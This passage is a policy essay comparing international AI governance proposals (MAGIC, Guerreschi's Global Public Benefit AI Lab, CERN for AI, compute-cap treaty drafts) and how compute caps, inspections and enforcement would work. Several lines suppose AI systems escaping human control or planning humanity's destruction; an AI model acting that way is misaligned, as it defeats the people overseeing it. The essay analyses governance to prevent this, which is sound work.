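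In 2024 the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative called itself the "critical enabler" of the UN Secretary-General's call for an IAEA for AI. Guterres had said that only member states could create such an agency, and Guerreschi proposed to bring them together. But the IAEA has never had the power over nuclear technology that his AI Safety Agency would have over dangerous AI. In *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, Guerreschi describes the IAEA as only a partial substitute for the atomic authority that Baruch proposed in 1946 and that was never created. He was using a popular label for something closer to Baruch's authority, and a government that supported an IAEA for AI might well have refused to give his agency that much power.

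### MAGIC's monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, took the idea of ownership further than anyone else discussed here. (Hausenloy is the researcher who later urged Trump to strike an AI deal with China.) They gave MAGIC four features:

- It is exclusive: the world's only facility for advanced AI.
- It puts safety first, and looks for new designs that people can understand and keep within limits.
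- It is among the most secure places on Earth, cut off from the internet and staffed by scientists who risk prison if they leak.
- It is collective, with the benefits going to all member countries.

Under the exclusivity rule, members would outlaw any training run outside MAGIC that used more than a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in training a model. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, had probably used about twenty times as much, so the rule would have banned training a similar model outside MAGIC. Governments would order cloud computing companies to block larger runs and check that other governments did the same. They would deny advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rule.

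MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would build stronger ones only after that succeeded, and if the proof failed it would stop and wait. Its first products would be narrow scientific systems for problems such as curing cancer, whose results it could share with every member at little cost. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, pairs MAGIC with a worldwide limit on computation so that no competitor could overtake it while it waited.

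Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. One laboratory may make slower progress on safety than many would. A wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, so they suggest letting many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Safety work can also backfire. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model and the method leaked, others could apply it to their largest models.

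They are too confident that it wouldn't leak. Their example is the Manhattan Project, which they say the US military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. It stayed secret from most Americans, but Stalin had several spies there, and one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. The paper also sets aside whether governments would agree to any of this, the question Guerreschi has spent most of his time on.

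In early 2024, Guerreschi listed "a proposed multinational AGI consortium" among several ideas similar to his own in *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public-private consortium*. He didn't discuss the consortium's proposed monopoly.

### Guerreschi's laboratory

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* (2024) describes Guerreschi's own proposed laboratory most fully. States and AI companies would join as partners, but the states would govern. Companies would contribute staff and some of their intellectual property. In return they would get a share of revenue and permanent access to whatever the Lab developed, and they could keep building and selling their own AI "within some limits". The first seven states and companies to join would receive temporary advantages. The Lab would pay dividends to member states and directly to their citizens, although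 Guerreschi gives no formula for dividing them.

He wanted to raise most of the money through project finance, in which lenders fund one project and are repaid from its earnings. Developers often pay for dams and power stations this way, because a buyer can sign a contract for the electricity before construction starts. Member states and client companies would buy the Lab's licences and services in advance, and sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and private investors would invest on the basis of those contracts. Investors would hold non-voting shares, to keep them from steering the Lab.

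An AI model can be out of date in a year, and Guerreschi wrote that the Lab's initial $15 billion would have to grow five- to tenfold annually to keep it at the forefront, unless somebody found much more efficient designs. Even at the lower rate, the Lab would need $75 billion in its second year, $375 billion in its third and almost $1.9 trillion in its fourth. He also expected it to be financially independent within three or four years, which is hard to reconcile with those sums. The four states whose diplomats he had met in Geneva had $130 billion in sovereign wealth between them, more than enough to pay for the first year.

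By about the start of 2025, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wanted a Lab "funded at several hundred billion dollars". It gave this figure in an application for enough money to pay one full-time employee. The figure was a more realistic estimate of what competing with the leading companies would cost.

The Lab would also need chips, which the United States could refuse to sell it. Guerreschi's answer was "mutual dependency", an idea he took from a former chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. The members would control enough of the supply chain that a superpower would also suffer if it cut them off, but they would not try to make everything themselves. Guerreschi compared this to the nuclear balance of terror, with trade in place of missiles, and noted that it would work only while advanced AI needs a lot of computing power.

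The Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea do have that leverage. But the states he had consulted in Geneva were African and South American, and he reported only "preliminary interest" from two unnamed EU members. He acknowledged that ASML and its German suppliers in turn depend on American companies. A bloc that included the Netherlands could bargain with the United States, but a bloc without any such country would depend on the United States far more than the United States depended on it.

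Guerreschi left open how much of a monopoly the Lab should have. It would at first compete with the companies, like a CERN for AI, but he hoped it could later merge with the superpowers' projects into a single global laboratory. In *Why should leading AI labs join an open coalition*, he wanted the Lab and a safety agency to "strictly manage and oversee" every dangerous part of AI development. That would make the Lab close to MAGIC, except that it would have shareholders.

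### Other plans for a shared laboratory

Around the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote the 2025 appeal to Trump for an AI deal, set out a staged version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Companies and countries would first work together to make chips and data centres secure against theft. They would then pool their safety research and agree on how much risk to accept. They would join forces to build AI well beyond human ability only after that, and then distribute weaker versions of it around the world. To get started, one company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would raise its share to 3%, and so on, so that no one takes a large risk alone.

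Brundage writes that his plan is "a lot like the Baruch Plan", but that he has "many disagreements" with the organisation calling for a Baruch Plan for AI. He doesn't list them. The two plans have a surprising amount in common, including a role for people chosen by lottery. The clearest difference from Guerreschi's 2024 plan is that Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning, with its closest allies and the main chipmaking countries joining early and China not much later.

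The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has more local aims. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* (2025) proposes a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would start with EU countries and partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. A board of member countries would have ultimate control, and two expert panels would oversee its mission and its decisions to scale up and release systems. CFG wants the laboratory to be able to advance the world's most powerful AI eventually, but says it should help Europe's economy and security "even if it doesn't do so from day one". CFG notes that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, so the laboratory would probably start well behind.

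Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed draft treaty among these plans. The treaty's structure is based on that of Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies set up in 1964. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the project and hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and eventually superintelligence. Members could train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP only if the project approved and could check that the model would not be able to automate much AI research. Other countries that kept to the limit would get a share of the profits and cheap access to the models, while those that didn't would lose all AI-related trade.

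Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would have 52%, the other eight founders would share 15%, countries in good standing would receive 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes, so passing them would require both the United States and some of its partners. To stop the United States from seizing the project, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model and have a switch that could shut down the data centres.

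An American president would find Forethought's proposal far easier to accept than the small and shrinking vote in Guerreschi's 2024 assembly. It is also much less fair to everyone else, as Forethought admits. China could join but not as a founder, and it isn't obvious why China would stop its own work to become a minority shareholder in an American-controlled project. Guerreschi's present plan does more to address that problem by making Trump and Xi joint leaders. He published his appeal three weeks after Forethought's draft and did not mention the draft or the plans from Brundage and CFG.

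The table lists the proposals roughly from the least exclusive to the most.

| Proposal | What the body builds | What others may still build |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA for AI | Nothing | Whatever national regulators allow |
| European CERN for AI | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | Anything |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | AI well beyond human ability | Anything at first, perhaps only weaker systems later |
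| Global Public Benefit AI Lab | The most capable AI that its parent organisation considers safe | Anything the organisation considers safe, perhaps except the most capable systems |
| Intelsat for AGI | AGI, then superintelligence | Models below 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and larger ones with permission |
| MAGIC | All AI above the limit | Models below about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

### Is a laboratory a distraction?

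An advocate of binding "red lines" argued in 2026 that a CERN for AI is a distraction. Merging the leading companies under a pause would make the world safer, but nobody is close to arranging it. Without a pause, a new laboratory would trail the companies by two or three generations, and they would carry on as before. A research centre would not restrain them either, because it would not supply the missing enforcement and political will. On this view, governments should first agree on what nobody may build and then create an inspectorate to check compliance. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both called for something like the IAEA at the New Delhi summit, so the idea has support at the leading companies, where it is most needed.

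The argument is persuasive about laboratories like CFG's, at least as a way of preventing a catastrophe, though Europe may want one for other reasons. It is weaker against Brundage, because inspectors would also need the secure chips and data centres that he wants to build first. The advocate's main precedent also weakens the argument, because the institution came before the red line. The IAEA opened eleven years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, although the treaty then gave the agency much more to inspect. Chemical weapons are a better example, since the same agreement created both the ban and its inspectorate.

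Guerreschi seems to have moved towards the same order of priorities without announcing it. His February 2026 appeal for a treaty against superintelligence didn't mention the Lab. But he sympathised with people who would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that "completely locks away" the benefits of advanced AI. The Lab was his way of delivering those benefits, so he needs another way if he has dropped it.

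### The exempt laboratory and "safe AGI"

Others object that an international laboratory would itself be dangerous. When Miotti helped draft a treaty limiting computation in 2023, one reader was glad that it contained no exemption for MAGIC. If the limit is low enough to exceed safely, countries will want to exceed it too, and will resent being told they can't. If the limit is high enough that exceeding it might be disastrous, MAGIC can't safely do so either, because an AI that escapes human control is no less dangerous when an international organisation built it.

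The reader leaves out the cases in between, where the danger depends on how carefully people work. A laboratory without rivals can test for a year and then decide to stop, which a company in a race can hardly do. This is an advantage if careful engineers can make such systems safe. If nobody knows how to control them, more testing time helps only if the laboratory is willing to accept bad results, despite having a large staff and dozens of governments waiting for the promised benefits. MAGIC would probably be safer than several companies racing each other, but it would be more dangerous than a universal ban, provided that such a ban could last.

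Guerreschi's plan needs no explicit exemption, because it bans only "unsafe" AI and the organisation that owns the Lab decides what counts as unsafe. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"* lists writing a "measurable, arbitrary definition" of safe AGI, and updating it regularly, among the organisation's first tasks. The definition would state what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, since proving perfect safety may be impossible. The organisation might also keep exclusive control of one or a few of the most capable systems, which Guerreschi calls "root safe AGI".

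He is right that somebody must choose a level of risk. MAGIC instead demands proof, which amounts to a permanent ban if no one can ever supply it. Brundage also wants governments and the public to debate the number openly, and gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as an example. Guerreschi gives no number, and the choice matters a great deal because the risk accumulates with each approval. If the organisation accepts a risk *r* each time it approves a new system, the chance of at least one catastrophe after *n* approvals is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, assuming the risks are independent. After twenty approvals, that chance is 18% if each carries a 1% risk, and 0.002% if each carries a one-in-a-million risk.

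Such a small risk is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in a million trials, engineers need about three million trials without a failure. Nobody can test three million times whether a new AI would take over the world, so the organisation would have to rely on theory and indirect tests. A definition can be "measurable" in the sense that a system either passes the tests or doesn't, but people may still learn little from the result about the risk they are taking.

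Regular updates would help with some mistakes. The Acheson-Lilienthal panel also had to separate safe activities from dangerous ones, and it relied partly on "denatured" nuclear fuel, which it thought would be very hard to use in a bomb. Within weeks, other scientists warned that denaturing alone could not remove the danger. An authority could have revised its rules in time, because turning fuel into a weapon is slow and inspectors might have noticed it. If the first definition of "safe AGI" is wrong about a system that can escape human control, it may be too late to revise it.

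The organisation would also have a financial interest in how strict the definition is. The Lab would earn money by licensing its systems and selling certificates of compliance, and its investors would expect to be repaid. A strict definition would delay its own products, while a loose one would also allow its competitors' products. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because the two jobs conflicted. Guerreschi puts the Lab and the safety agency in separate parts of his organisation, but the same governments would oversee both and collect the dividends.

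In his 2024 description of the Lab, he goes further and allows that the organisation might one day decide, after wide consultation, to relax its protections against loss of control "or even intentionally unleash a Superintelligence". It might do so if safety research had advanced far enough, or if someone else was about to release a more dangerous superintelligence. The second condition is also the reasoning behind the present race, which a worldwide ban is supposed to end. In his February 2026 appeal, he doesn't say who, if anyone, could vote to lift the ban.

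## Compute caps, pause campaigns and a halt to superintelligence

A ban on dangerous AI needs a test that inspectors can apply before a system exists, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Most proposed bans use the amount of computation in training, measured in FLOP, and would forbid any training run above a set amount, a rule called a compute cap.

Researchers estimate training computation by multiplying six by the number of parameters in a model (the numbers that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

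6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Inspectors can check that figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and might manage 40% of that in practice. A thousand of them would finish this run in 1.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or nearly six months. If a company declared a tenth of the computation but kept a thousand chips busy for six months, inspectors would have reason to question its declaration.

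Treaty drafters usually choose lower compute thresholds than lawmakers have. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals and finds thresholds for regulation between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>.

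### Four drafts

Scholefield and colleagues also proposed a treaty under which a pause would depend on safety audits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had already proposed a fixed limit in a short text. Miotti also helped propose MAGIC. PauseAI (2024) published a list of demands for its campaign. The longest draft treaty is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a commentary on each article.

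| Proposal | Limit | Who must join | Checks | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, safety rules above 10<sup>21</sup> | Any two states can bring it into force | States report their own chips and promise to negotiate an agency | Compelling evidence that the agency can build and deploy superintelligence safely |
| PauseAI | Pause above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 10<sup>12</sup> parameters or GPT-4's abilities | All UN members | An agency like the IAEA, chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers | A guarantee of safety, with democratic control |
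| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a threshold that government safety institutes set, and a pause if they find unacceptable risk | At least the US and China | Audits, reports from cloud companies, chip tracking, inspections | Presumably a finding that the risk has become acceptable |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, approval needed above 10<sup>22</sup> | The US and China first, then nearly everyone | Chip registers, resident inspectors, interviews with researchers, intelligence agencies | Possibly a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus and controls on misuse |

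Miotti and Wasil's draft has serious gaps. It bans the possession and use of models above the limit, which in 2023 would have meant switching off GPT-4. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Many were free to download, so governments could not realistically stop people from using them. The MIRI draft lets people keep old models and caps any further training of them at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Miotti and Wasil also count only 32-bit operations. On a literal reading, this excludes most of AI companies' training, which uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The MIRI draft closes this loophole too.

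PauseAI's third test, whether a model is expected to exceed GPT-4, catches small, efficient models that a cap would miss, but someone has to guess the answer before training starts. The agency PauseAI proposes would also have to approve every new training run above a certain size. It suggests a threshold of a billion parameters, which is lower than the 1.5 billion in GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. By February 2025 PauseAI (2025) was asking for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems. Four months earlier it had written that such systems should never be trained if the alignment problem (how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) is never solved.

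Governments could accept the conditional treaty most easily, since it stops nothing until an audit goes badly. But the audits aren't reliable enough to decide when to stop. Scholefield and colleagues themselves report that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. Each institute would probably test its own country's companies, because testing requires access to secrets. China and the United States would then have to trust each other's agencies to judge whether their own countries' models were safe.

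Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody would want to test for that directly, so they presume in their draft that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build one. Baruch's plan treated unlicensed atomic plants the same way.

### How quickly a cap weakens

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Neither Biden's reporting rule nor Forethought's limit of 10<sup>27</sup> would have covered them. Kaplan gave only an upper bound, so a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>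 might still have stopped them.

Lower caps also become less effective as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, a training run at a fixed cap *C* will, after *t* years, be equivalent to a run of *C* × 6<sup>*t*</sup> today. The table starts from a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

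| Years | What a run at the fixed cap is worth today (FLOP) | Cap that would hold capabilities still (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1 | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

After about 2.6 years, a legal run would match what 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP buys now.

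The drafters expected this and would lower the limits over time. Miotti and Wasil would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, but after a year it would be six times weaker. Reviewing it every two months would limit the weakening between reviews to about 35%. In the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the US and China approve it.

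Lowering the cap eventually makes it unenforceable. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. They calculate that 16 of them, running at half their top 8-bit speed, reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. At the sixfold rate, the cap would have to fall to 10<sup>22</sup> in about 2.6 years, and the owner of a legal cluster could then exceed it in about a week without any inspector noticing. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues assumed, the cap would reach that level in 4.2 years.

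They therefore want to restrict research as well. Their draft covers more efficient ways of training general AI, better AI chips, and methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. Where the treaty body prohibits such work outright, countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it. The drafters admit that this is normally a bad idea, but a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, and nobody could lower a cap quickly enough to offset another advance like that. PauseAI suggests considering limits on publishing new training algorithms and on improvements in computer hardware.

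Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right, a cap would slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers could no longer test their ideas at full scale. The sixfold rate would then probably fall.

Two other developments are harder for the drafters to deal with. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index of benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models. These models do much of their computation when people use them, and a limit on training doesn't count it. The MIRI draft also assumes that existing models are too weak to help much to build superintelligence, which its drafters thought was true in August 2025. AI companies now use their models for a growing share of their own research. Inspectors would have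 to monitor what people ask the models to do, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such controls would be more invasive than the ones they designed.

### Guerreschi and the pause campaigners

Guerreschi is allied with the pause campaigners and lists both PauseAI and AITreaty.org as members of his coalition. AITreaty.org's open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, calls for a modest version of his plan, with a compute cap that falls as algorithms improve, a commission to monitor compliance and a "CERN for AI Safety". Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI worked with Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues on *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block dangerous training by cutting off access to computing power.

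Guerreschi asks for more than the campaigners do. When he launched the coalition in 2024, he wanted a federal organisation to manage AI's "immense risks and opportunities in the interest of all". A pause needs an inspectorate only while it lasts, but his organisation would be permanent and would share out AI's benefits. He also wants power and wealth to become less concentrated. The campaigners touch on these matters too. Miotti and Wasil's proposal includes a one-sentence article on sharing benefits, and PauseAI doesn't want any single company or country to control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the ban. They treat these problems as reasons to prolong a halt, whereas Guerreschi wants the treaty itself to solve them.

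In 2024 Guerreschi and PauseAI were allies, but they disagreed about training more capable models. His Global Public Benefit AI Lab was supposed to stay at the forefront with the most capable "safe" AI, which would have meant training models well beyond GPT-4. PauseAI wanted nobody to do that without a guarantee of safety. Around September 2025 Guerreschi moved most of the way towards PauseAI's position. He described a treaty that would ban superintelligence everywhere until there was strong evidence that it would be safe for humanity, conscious and happy. The treaty would also forbid uploading human brains if the copies could suffer, and would give rights to any conscious beings that people created.

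Guerreschi's condition for lifting the ban is stricter than any in the four drafts. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Scientists and voters could in principle satisfy that. There is no accepted test for whether a machine is conscious, let alone happy, so Guerreschi's ban could continue even after the safety problem is completely solved. He has good moral reasons for the condition if digital minds can suffer. But it also gives Trump and Xi another unfamiliar term to agree on, and he doesn't mention it in his February 2026 appeal.

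Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, now also calls for banning superintelligence by name, arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Such a ban still needs a measurable trigger, for which Guerreschi has not proposed a number.

### Enforcement

The MIRI draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, and bring it into a declared site. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would monitor power use and network traffic at the declared sites, and rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results matched. Slow connections between the chips could let people run existing models while making large training runs impractical. Governments would also interview AI researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues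 estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for this to be feasible.

Small data centres are the weak point. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Under their assumptions, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the 10<sup>24</sup> cap in 12 days, and 100 would pass it in four months. The cap leaves some margin, because the same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. But that margin shrinks as algorithms improve, so the inspections depend on the research ban. The ban is harder to verify, since a few people with ordinary computers could break it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged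 that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

The draft also allows the kind of veto that Baruch opposed. A country that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of an order from the treaty's Executive Council. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, yet under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In practice, the United States and China would have to rely on their own spies and satellites, as the Americans and Soviets did to verify missile treaties.

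If a country cheats openly, the others could start with sanctions, then disrupt its work by other means. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that saving humanity could justify limited military action, or even war if the other side escalates. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The precedent is mixed, since Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA's inspectors within weeks. Nobody could safely strike the United States or China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

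Guerreschi promises more than the MIRI draft but explains much less about what governments would be signing. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI says thirteen pages of the Strategic Memo contain "enforcement mechanisms designed to prevent both ASI and authoritarianism" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In February 2026 Guerreschi wrote that the treaty's "inherent dynamics", together with the way countries would negotiate it, make it likely or highly likely that the treaty would prevent both. The memo's public summaries state that these safeguards exist, but they give no limit on computation and no rule for inspections, and they don't identify anyone who could overrule the enforcers.

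### The power to enforce a ban

An organisation that can locate every large computer, read training data, question scientists and switch off chips could do a lot of harm in the wrong hands. Guerreschi takes this risk seriously and finds it understandable that people fear a treaty could turn into an authoritarian dystopia.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course is much worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might end up with unrivalled power. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest sharing control between countries, defining powers narrowly and working openly.

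The comparison is fair but limited, because it covers only a ban and an unregulated race. The conditional treaty would also slow the race, and it would not require governments to track AI researchers. The case for the harsher measures must therefore depend on the claim that milder ones would fail to prevent extinction, which is what Scher and colleagues mainly believe.

The two-country council protects the United States and China from each other, but it does little for anyone else. A university in Manchester that wanted to train a model on 16 H100s for more than about a week would generally need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both physically present, and either could refuse. The treaty body could exempt medical research and other safe work, but the United States and China could each veto the exemption. The rules might last for decades, and countries that stayed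 out would generally be unable to buy AI chips from members.

MIRI's treaty body would not build AI. Anyone who captured it would gain a register of chips and a team of inspectors, which is dangerous, but they would not gain a superintelligence. Guerreschi's 2024 organisation would have both enforced the ban and owned the most capable AI. It therefore needed much stronger safeguards, and its elected delegates and weighted votes provided some. His present strategy begins with Trump and Xi instead, and he hasn't explained publicly how a treaty that two presidents start would leave them with less power over everyone else.
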